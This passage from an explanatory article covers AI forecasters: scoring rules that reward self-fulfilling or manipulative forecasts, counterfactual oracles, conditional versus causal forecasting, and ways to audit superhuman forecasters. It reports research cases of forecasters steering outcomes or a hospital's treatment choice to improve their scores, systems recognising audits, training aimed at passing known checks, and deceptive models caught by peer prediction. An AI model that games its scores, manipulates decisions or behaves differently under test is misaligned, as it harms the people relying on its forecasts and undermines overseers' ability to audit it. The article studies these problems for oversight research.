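If the forecaster predicts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, that becomes the actual chance. But a forecast of 100% gets the best score, even though it makes a run only 94.6% likely. It scores best because the more predictable outcome outweighs the small error.

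This can happen even if only one forecast is correct. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% plus half the published forecast. Then 60% is the only forecast that matches the chance it produces, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. Announcing 100% raises the chance to 80% but lowers the expected score to 0.20, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single correct forecast in which a false one scores better. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown in a simpler model that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed rules that use audits to discourage it. If several forecasts would come true, the score also favours the extreme ones, so of the forecasts in the table, the forecaster would never choose 60% over both 10% and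 90%.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found proper scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small. But suppose each change in the forecast moves the real probability by up to half as much. To keep the error to about one percentage point, their rule would have to make accuracy near 67% about 360 times as important as accuracy near 50%, so a model trained on it might forecast badly around 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

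These results describe a forecaster that knows its influence and does whatever improves its score. They don't show that today's language models behave this way. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) note that a model trained on historical text has never seen its own forecasts change an outcome, so its training gives it no reason either to account for its influence or to ignore it. They worry about what a very capable model might do, because the most predictable worlds are not generally good ones (living people, for example, are harder to predict than dead ones).

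Developers can remove the incentive by training the forecaster in repeated steps. At each step, they treat the current chance of a run as fixed, adjust the forecast to match it and observe the new chance. In the table's example, a forecaster that starts at 30% moves to 24.6% and eventually settles at 10%. One that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and settles at 90%. LawZero's proposal to ignore the effects of answers during training has a similar aim. The forecaster no longer chooses an outcome to improve its score, but its starting forecast can still determine whether the bank suffers a run.

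### Hiding the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read its answer. In a small, random share of cases, its operators never see the answer, and an automatic system scores it against the outcome. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets a score of zero whatever it said. Manipulating readers can't improve its score, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if the answer stayed hidden. If customers who read no forecast stay calm, the oracle would give the first bank a 5% chance of a run.

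A forecast can become wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the forecast was 6. For that company, the only forecast that would have come true after publication was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody read its answers.

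People may want the hidden-answer forecast for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that a forecast of a danger should ideally prevent it. If an oracle predicts a flood on the assumption that nobody reads the warning, the town can read it and build a barrier to prevent the flood. But an investor deciding what to pay for a company needs to know its profit after the forecast becomes public.

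The design has other drawbacks. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets only one useful score for every hundred questions. The automatic system must also be able to determine the outcome, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. And the operators can't consult a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's forecast.

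Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider restricting an oracle to yes-or-no answers, which makes it harder for the oracle to slip in manipulative messages. This doesn't protect the bank from a run, since a published "yes" is enough to start one.

Hubinger and colleagues consider getting the same effect without special training, by asking a model to predict a world in which nobody reads its forecast. Because people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, the model might infer that something strange had happened in that world, such as a deceptive AI system taking over. People could avoid this by committing in advance to let a random number decide whether they look at the answer. The model would then attribute the unread forecast to the random number, but it might not treat the number as truly random. Other AI systems might also predict the hidden answer and act on it, which would restore the forecast's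 influence. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore generally pessimistic about this approach, and somewhat more hopeful about asking for predictions of worlds without powerful AI.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer knows its assumption is false. Heitzig would let the oracle influence events, but it would report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so it could not choose among the forecasts that come true. Suppose the chance of a run at Oesterheld and colleagues' bank is 30% when nobody publishes anything. Under mild assumptions about how people react to ranges, the oracle would report 10% to 30%, where 30% is the starting point and 10% is the forecast that repeated updating would reach. This range leaves out 90%, which could also come true. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast would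 report 10% to 90%, which gives customers very little information.

### The option nobody tries

Another remedy is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. In the Covid example, no single forecast is correct, but the conditional forecasts of few infections with distancing and many without it are both correct. The forecast influences infections only through the decision about distancing, so once the question specifies that decision, the right answer no longer depends on the forecast.

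However, the forecaster can still influence which decision people make. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that can be restated with two treatments, which have a 50% and a 25% chance of success. The hospital uses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the hospital chooses the first treatment, whose outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the forecaster instead lowers its forecast for the first treatment to 20%, the hospital chooses the second, and the expected score improves to about 0.19.

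The forecaster's excellent record would not reveal this, even though the patients lose half of their chance of success. The forecast for the second treatment is exactly right, and nobody tests the false one. The two forecasts are also coherent, because probability theory doesn't constrain how the success rates of two treatments are related.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and described ways around that limit. The hospital could reward the forecaster for successful treatments instead of accurate forecasts, and add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster wouldn't gain by steering the hospital towards a worse treatment, so the hospital needs some idea of how much the treatments differ. Alternatively, it could collect results from many patients and estimate how far the forecasts were from the real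 success rates. Easy questions would then give the forecaster no advantage, but the hospital still couldn't score forecasts about a treatment that nobody receives. If it sometimes chose at random, it would get results for every treatment, but some patients would receive the worse one.

### An economy that decides an election

Even an honest conditional forecast may not answer a decision maker's question. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad at the next election. The Democrats, who are in opposition, have an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and a 20% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later if it was bad at the election, and a 20% chance if it was good.

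If the Democrats win, the economy was probably already bad, so the chance that it will be bad the next year is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

If the Democrats lose, the risk is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. Both conditional forecasts are correct. They also pass the ExpEvidence check, since the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 equals the overall risk of 0.45. A voter who compared 60% with 30% might conclude that a Democratic victory doubles the risk, even though it has no effect on it.

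The comparison can even make a victory that lowers the risk appear to raise it. Suppose a Democratic victory would lower the risk by ten percentage points in either kind of economy. The conditional forecast after a Democratic win would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, well above the 0.30 after a loss.

Statisticians distinguish the conditional probability, P(Y | X), from P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when somebody makes X happen without changing anything that came before. To find P(Y | do(X)), one can forecast Y given X for each state of the economy, then average the forecasts, weighting each state by how common it is overall. For a Democratic win this gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, compared with 0.45 for a loss, which correctly shows that the victory helps.

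Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI systems could do this with many more variables, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce about a thousand cases, far too many for people but manageable for a machine. The result is causal only if the variables include every important common cause of the decision and the outcome. A consistency check can confirm that the forecasts for these cases are consistent with each other, but it can't show that a common cause is missing.

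FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model forecast about 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The first figure was higher because the model expected Congress to pass the law only after a severe shock, which would probably bring damage too, and not because it expected the pause to cause a disaster. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance, so its forecasts are coherent with an overall probability of 0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08, or about 8.8%. By the model's own estimate, there is a 98.5% chance that the law won't pass, in which case nobody can score the 62%.

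FutureSearch's ordinary conditional tool predicts both branches together to keep them coherent, according to its page *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. That coherence would not have made the 62% less misleading. For causal questions, the company now tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to make the decision. This approach is meant for decisions such as awarding a grant, where one person decides soon, supplies the relevant facts and can't easily reverse the choice. FutureSearch judges from the forecaster's reasoning that it works as well as a great human adviser, but the company sells the product and reports no test against known effects.

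### Replaying the same world

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well AI systems handle conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that earlier systems were markedly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and the models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. By November 2026, the experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement. They still considered AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

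Researchers can use the institute's *Freeciv* games to separate conditional probabilities from causal ones. Suppose they replay a game 1,000 times from turn 60. One civilisation becomes a republic in 300 of the replays and ends up richest in 180 of those, so the conditional probability is 60%. But it may tend to become a republic when it is already doing well. To find the causal probability, the researchers edit the saved game so that the civilisation becomes a republic at once, then replay that version 1,000 times. If it ends up richest in 400 of these games, the causal probability is 40%.

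Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tried two such edits in *ForecastBench-Sim*, changing a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. They present these as demonstrations, and they scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game. In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) expanded the study under the same title, replaying each of eight games 1,000 times and testing 24 models. The models read a report on turn 60 and made forecasts, then learned one fact about what happened later and answered again.

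When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they often moved by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. The table shows the average squared distance from the true conditional probability, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Error |
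|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 |
| How often similar events happened in other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True probability before learning the fact | 0.015 |

No model beat the second row. No model beat the equivalent baseline on ordinary *Freeciv* questions with middling probabilities either, so this doesn't show that conditions were the main difficulty. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings available and gave the models only a written report of the game, so the results may understate what the models can do.

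The November study tested causal questions in a simulated epidemic instead. The models read about the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 people, then predicted new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. This was an easier causal problem than the election because the vaccination was stated in the question, so no hidden cause affected both vaccination and infections.

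Neither study compared a model's conditional and causal forecasts for the same event, so neither shows whether a model can tell the two apart. *Freeciv* could provide that test. Skill in a game may not carry over to politics, but at least one fault, underestimating the chance of high outcomes, appears in both simulated and real data. At the longest *Freeciv* horizon, about 56% of outcomes exceeded a level that the models gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. When Lee and colleagues tested models on historical measles outbreaks in the United States, 82% of outcomes exceeded that level at 20 weeks.

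## How could a forecaster better than any human be audited?

People can judge a chess engine that none of them could beat by seeing who wins its games, even if they can't reliably say whether one of its moves was a mistake. They can likewise score forecasts that resolve soon using only the outcomes. Forecasts about the distant future are harder to audit. Suppose a health ministry wants to know the chance of a severe pandemic by 2045 and is considering an AI forecaster that beats every human expert on questions about the coming months. The ministry could score the system on short-term questions, run consistency checks on its long-term forecasts, ask it related questions in separate sessions, and have an adversary write new checks.

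### Short-term questions and their outcomes

The ministry would start with questions about events that haven't happened yet, since tests on past events can leak the answers. It would store each forecast, wait for the outcome and calculate the Brier score. With enough questions, it could detect poor calibration and lack of skill. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a forecaster improves on the human crowd, because a system can match the crowd's score by finding and copying its forecast.

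The results apply only to the kinds of question in the test. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and only 297 concerned health or biology. A good average score on that set would give the health ministry little evidence of how well the system forecasts pandemics.

A forecaster can also earn a good score by gambling on an election result, as described earlier. Consistency checks wouldn't expose this, because the forecasts could be perfectly coherent. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether language models gambled this way, since the models weren't very consistent, but a more coherent system could. They suggest testing a forecaster over several separate periods, so that no single event affects all the results. If each of five periods had one major event with even odds, a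 gambler would have a 1 in 32 chance of guessing all five correctly.

### Long-term questions in separate sessions

The ministry can't score a forecast for 2045 yet, but it can ask for the probability of a severe pandemic by 2045, of no severe pandemic by 2045, and of a severe pandemic by 2035. If the answers contradict each other, the ministry knows about 20 years early that at least one is wrong. Consistent answers could still all be wrong.

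Asking each question in its own session prevents the forecaster from adjusting an answer to match its earlier ones, but it may still be able to work out the related question. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin each answer by writing the opposite question and then to answer both together. The share of strong violations on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, even though the paired questions were still asked in separate sessions. GPT-4 did not improve on paraphrases or Bayes' rule. A developer who knew which checks the ministry would use could therefore teach a system to pass them without making its forecasts more consistent in general. The ministry can guard against this by keeping some kinds of check secret.

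A capable system might also recognise an audit. Machine-written combinations of events don't look much like the questions people normally ask, and a system that noticed the difference could answer them more carefully. The ministry would then measure the system's best work instead of its usual work. It could reduce this risk by building checks from questions its own staff have asked and mixing them into ordinary use. If the system were much less consistent on these than on obvious test questions, that would be a warning that it may treat tests differently. Similar scores would be less informative, because the system might have recognised both kinds as tests.

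### An adversary that writes new checks

Random questions may miss rare but serious failures. Fluri and colleagues first looked for contradictions in Leela Chess Zero's ratings by generating positions at random. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that have produced the largest contradictions so far. In its first run, this search found very large contradictions in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. It found small contradictions less often, in 8.9% of positions compared with 15%, because it selects for large ones.

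Access to a model's internal workings can make inconsistencies easier to find. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicted from the facts of a legal case whether a court would find a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily changed half of its predictions of "no violation". The health ministry would therefore learn more from an audit if the developer let it inspect the model.

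Paleka and colleagues suggest, as a training method, an adversarial agent that writes checks it expects the forecaster to fail. Such an agent would also suit an audit. It would write a question tuple, the forecaster would answer each question in a separate session, and a program would calculate the guaranteed profit from betting against the answers. That profit would be the agent's reward, so it would learn where the forecaster is weakest.

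The audit would also need an independent verifier. Without one, the adversary could earn large rewards by writing questions that don't quite match, such as an event and a supposed negation that has a different deadline. People would then have to examine the worst violations by hand.

The ministry needs a random sample of questions to estimate how often the forecaster contradicts itself in ordinary use. The adversary's success rate doesn't measure this, because the adversary picks unusually difficult questions. If the adversary finds nothing, the forecaster may be consistent, or the adversary may not be good enough to find its contradictions. Fluri and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can find the important inconsistencies efficiently.

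### The benchmark that resolves in 2028

Paleka and colleagues have released a set of long-term checks that an auditor could use. They had language models write 900 questions, dated 1 October 2024, about events by the end of 2028. The questions include whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union and whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. The researchers built 3,000 tuples from these questions, 300 for each of their ten checks.

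They tested only GPT-4o on the benchmark, as a baseline. Chandak and colleagues later used the benchmark to test Qwen3-8B, a small model, before and after training it to forecast. The table compares GPT-4o with the trained model, OpenForecaster-8B. The losses are average arbitrage metrics, so lower is better.

| Check | Tuples GPT-4o failed | GPT-4o's average loss | OpenForecaster-8B's average loss |
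|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 66% | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| CondCond | 65% | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| But | 58% | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Negation | 49% | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| AndOr | 46% | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 37% | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Or | 36% | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| ExpEvidence | 35% | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| And | 23% | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Consequence | 7% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| All ten | | 0.029 | 0.026 |

The small model's loss was slightly lower than GPT-4o's overall but nearly twice as high on Negation, so which model looks better could depend on the choice of checks. Neither result shows how consistent the best forecasters of late 2026 are.

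Once the questions resolve, researchers can use the benchmark to test whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead, which no one can test yet. The correlations that Paleka and colleagues found came from questions that resolved within a few months. They published GPT-4o's forecasts, so researchers can then check whether its inconsistent answers were also less accurate. To learn whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate, researchers will also need forecasts that many models made well before 2028. Even then, all 900 questions cover the same few years, so one unexpected recession or war could affect many outcomes.

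The benchmark also becomes less of a test of long-term forecasting as time passes. In October 2024, its questions looked more than three years ahead, but a model that answers them in December 2026 has two more years of news. Some questions may already have an answer. For example, if Australia's growth is below 3% in the middle year of the period, three years of 3% growth in a row are impossible. Paleka and colleagues call the benchmark a prototype for one that researchers would keep renewing.

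A model can't memorise the answers because they aren't known yet, so accidental training on the benchmark does less damage than usual. But a developer could deliberately train a model to answer these particular tuples consistently. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future version of the benchmark secret.

### What 59 passes in a row prove

Suppose a forecaster passes every check in the ministry's random sample. If it fails a fraction p of all such checks, the chance that it passes n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance of 59 straight passes is

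0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485.

A forecaster with a failure rate of 5% or more would therefore pass all 59 checks less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 passes with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. If one check fails, the ministry needs 93 checks instead of 59 to support the 5% bound.

The 2028 benchmark seems just large enough for the 0.1% bound, but its 3,000 tuples are not independent because they share 900 base questions. A forecaster that understands one question well may pass every tuple that contains it. In an extreme case, 59 tuples might provide no more evidence than ten independent ones, and passing ten only shows that the failure rate is below about 26%.

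The bound also applies only to questions like those in the sample. Yuan and colleagues checked 50 machine-written groups for each of three kinds of logical relation and found no errors, which gave an upper limit of 5.82% on the error rate for each kind. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the limit to 1.98%, but only for an equal mix of the three kinds, so one kind could still have a higher error rate. Similarly, a forecaster could pass 59 checks on elections and sport and still contradict itself about pandemics.

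The ministry must also fix the sample size in advance and report every attempt. If a forecaster fails 5% of checks and its developer runs 20 batches of 59 checks, there is a 63% chance that at least one batch will contain no failures, and publishing only that batch would be misleading.

Even a correctly calculated bound limits only how often the forecaster contradicts itself, not how often or how badly its forecasts are wrong.

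### Questions that people barely understand

Fluri and colleagues' method works only if people can verify how questions are related, even when they don't know the answers. People can do this for negation on almost any subject. Someone who knows nothing about virology, for example, can still write the opposite of a question about a virus.

It is harder to tell whether one event guarantees another. Suppose an auditor assumes that any virus that can enter human cells in the laboratory can also infect people. A superhuman forecaster might account for an exception the auditor doesn't know about, and give infection a lower probability than entry into cells. It would then fail the Consequence check because the auditor's assumption was wrong.

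The auditor can avoid such mistakes by using only relations that are clear from the wording, but this leaves the forecaster's specialist knowledge largely untested. Alternatively, the adversary could provide a step-by-step argument that one event guarantees another, and experts could check it. Following an argument is often easier than finding one, so this would extend the audit to some relations that people wouldn't have thought of. This wouldn't help with relations that depend on arguments nobody can follow.

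### From months to decades

A forecaster can have an excellent short-term record and still be badly wrong about the long term. Suppose the real chance of a severe pandemic is 2% a year, but a forecaster believes it is 1%. On a question about next year, its expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by 0.01², or 0.0001. It would take an enormous number of questions to detect this difference. Over 20 years, the real probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, while the forecaster would say 18%. On a question about that whole period, its expected score is worse by about 0.023, more than 200 times as much.

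Consistency checks can't detect this error, because 1% a year and 18% over 20 years are coherent. They would catch a forecaster that gave 2% for each year, assuming no earlier pandemic, but 18% for the whole period. They can therefore tie a long-term forecast to short-term ones, which the ministry can eventually score. But the link is only as reliable as the forecasts for the later years, and the risk in 2044 may differ from today's because of changes in medicine or farming.

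There is some evidence that accuracy declines with time. Chandak and colleagues tested several models on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, and both accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from month to month. This is weak evidence about what happens over decades, because the period was only four months, each month had different questions, and the models could read news from up to a month before each event.

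Training on outcomes may not solve the problem either. Developers can train a model on past questions in date order, so that it doesn't learn about later events before predicting earlier ones. But by the time the model reaches each question, it has already learned what happened shortly before. Paleka and colleagues warn that training this way teaches the model to predict only over short periods.

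### Scoring forecasters against each other

If outcomes arrive too late, the ministry could compare forecasters with one another. Researchers have developed several ways to do this that reward more than agreement.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person answers a question and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. Suppose a panel is asked whether there will be a severe pandemic by 2045, and everyone predicts that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, while those who said no score log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. Everyone also earns points for predicting the shares accurately. Honest answers are expected to score better because people who hold an opinion should treat their own view as evidence that others hold it too, and so expect it to be more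 common than the rest of the panel predicts. The method therefore encourages people to say what they believe, whether or not their beliefs are true.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed a simpler method. They divide forecasters with good records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If you expect the other group to work hard and come close to the truth, your best prediction of their median is your own best estimate of the truth.

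In a randomised experiment, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with neither incentive. Karger and colleagues then had highly accurate forecasters estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from Covid. No outcome could settle these causal questions. The two groups reached similar conclusions, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight.

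The method can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could agree on 500 million after careful research, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero after no work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that one of the three always does careful research, the others have to do the same to match that person's answer.

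Private information causes a problem that would be worse for a superhuman forecaster. If someone finds an important article in a language that few people read, and the other group probably hasn't seen it, the best strategy is to ignore it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team is unlikely to miss such information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article and shares what they find, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if each person has only a 1% chance of finding a more difficult insight, the team will miss it 61% of the time. The superhuman forecaster would then do better by leaving out what only it knows. An AI system that learned to predict a human panel's median would become a human simulator.

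In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. They argue that even modest improvements in forecasts over the next one to five years would be extremely valuable. Improvements limited to that range would still leave most of the period before 2045 uncovered.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related idea, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer it read earns

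log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

If the estimate rises from 50% to 80%, the reward is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. An uninformative answer earns nothing. The method relies on an asymmetry: someone who can solve a difficult problem can often guess others' mistakes, while someone who can't solve it is less able to predict the right solution.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model gains by lying while the others are honest. A similar result holds approximately for models with different beliefs, if there are enough of them and they are varied enough.

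In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as Llama. Peer prediction still worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. In another test, models that judged answers directly were worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

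These results are promising for the ministry, which would also have to judge a system more capable than itself. But the researchers measured accuracy on questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law, and none of the questions were forecasts. In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. The theorems cover a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion between models largely to future research.

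### When every forecaster makes the same mistake

Forecasters can agree on a wrong answer without colluding. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. He counts this forecast among their failures.

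Suppose one forecaster had privately believed the chance was 30%, and the other group's median was 5%. The table shows how reciprocal scoring would have treated that forecaster. Lower is better in both columns.

| Reported forecast | Squared distance from the other group's median | Brier score if AI solves a problem in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.9025 |
| 30% | 0.0625 | 0.49 |

Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the forecaster for hiding the better estimate. Peer prediction has a similar weakness, because forecasts that share a bias predict one another well. The Bayesian truth serum could have highlighted a minority with higher estimates, if that minority was larger than people predicted, but it can't reveal a possibility that nobody on the panel takes seriously. Consistency checks would have passed a forecast of 5% for a solution and 95% for no solution.

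AI forecasters are especially likely to share errors with people and with each other because they learn from much of the same text, including human forecasts. If the ministry compared several systems built on the same underlying model, their agreement would be even weaker evidence that their forecasts were accurate.

One surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were biased, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, but one unexpectedly capable model can reach many milestones at once, so a dozen missed forecasts may reflect only one or two independent mistakes. According to Alexander, some experts doubt there is a general problem with forecasting AI.

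The ministry can look for such biases by scoring each subject separately and checking whether events tend to happen earlier or later than the system forecast. It could then adjust future forecasts, although an adjustment based on a few years of rapid progress would overshoot if progress slowed. Underestimating AI progress can also distort forecasts on questions that don't mention AI. The chance of a severe pandemic by 2045, for example, depends partly on how much AI speeds up vaccine development and how much it helps people create dangerous viruses. The system could misjudge both effects and still give the ministry coherent forecasts.
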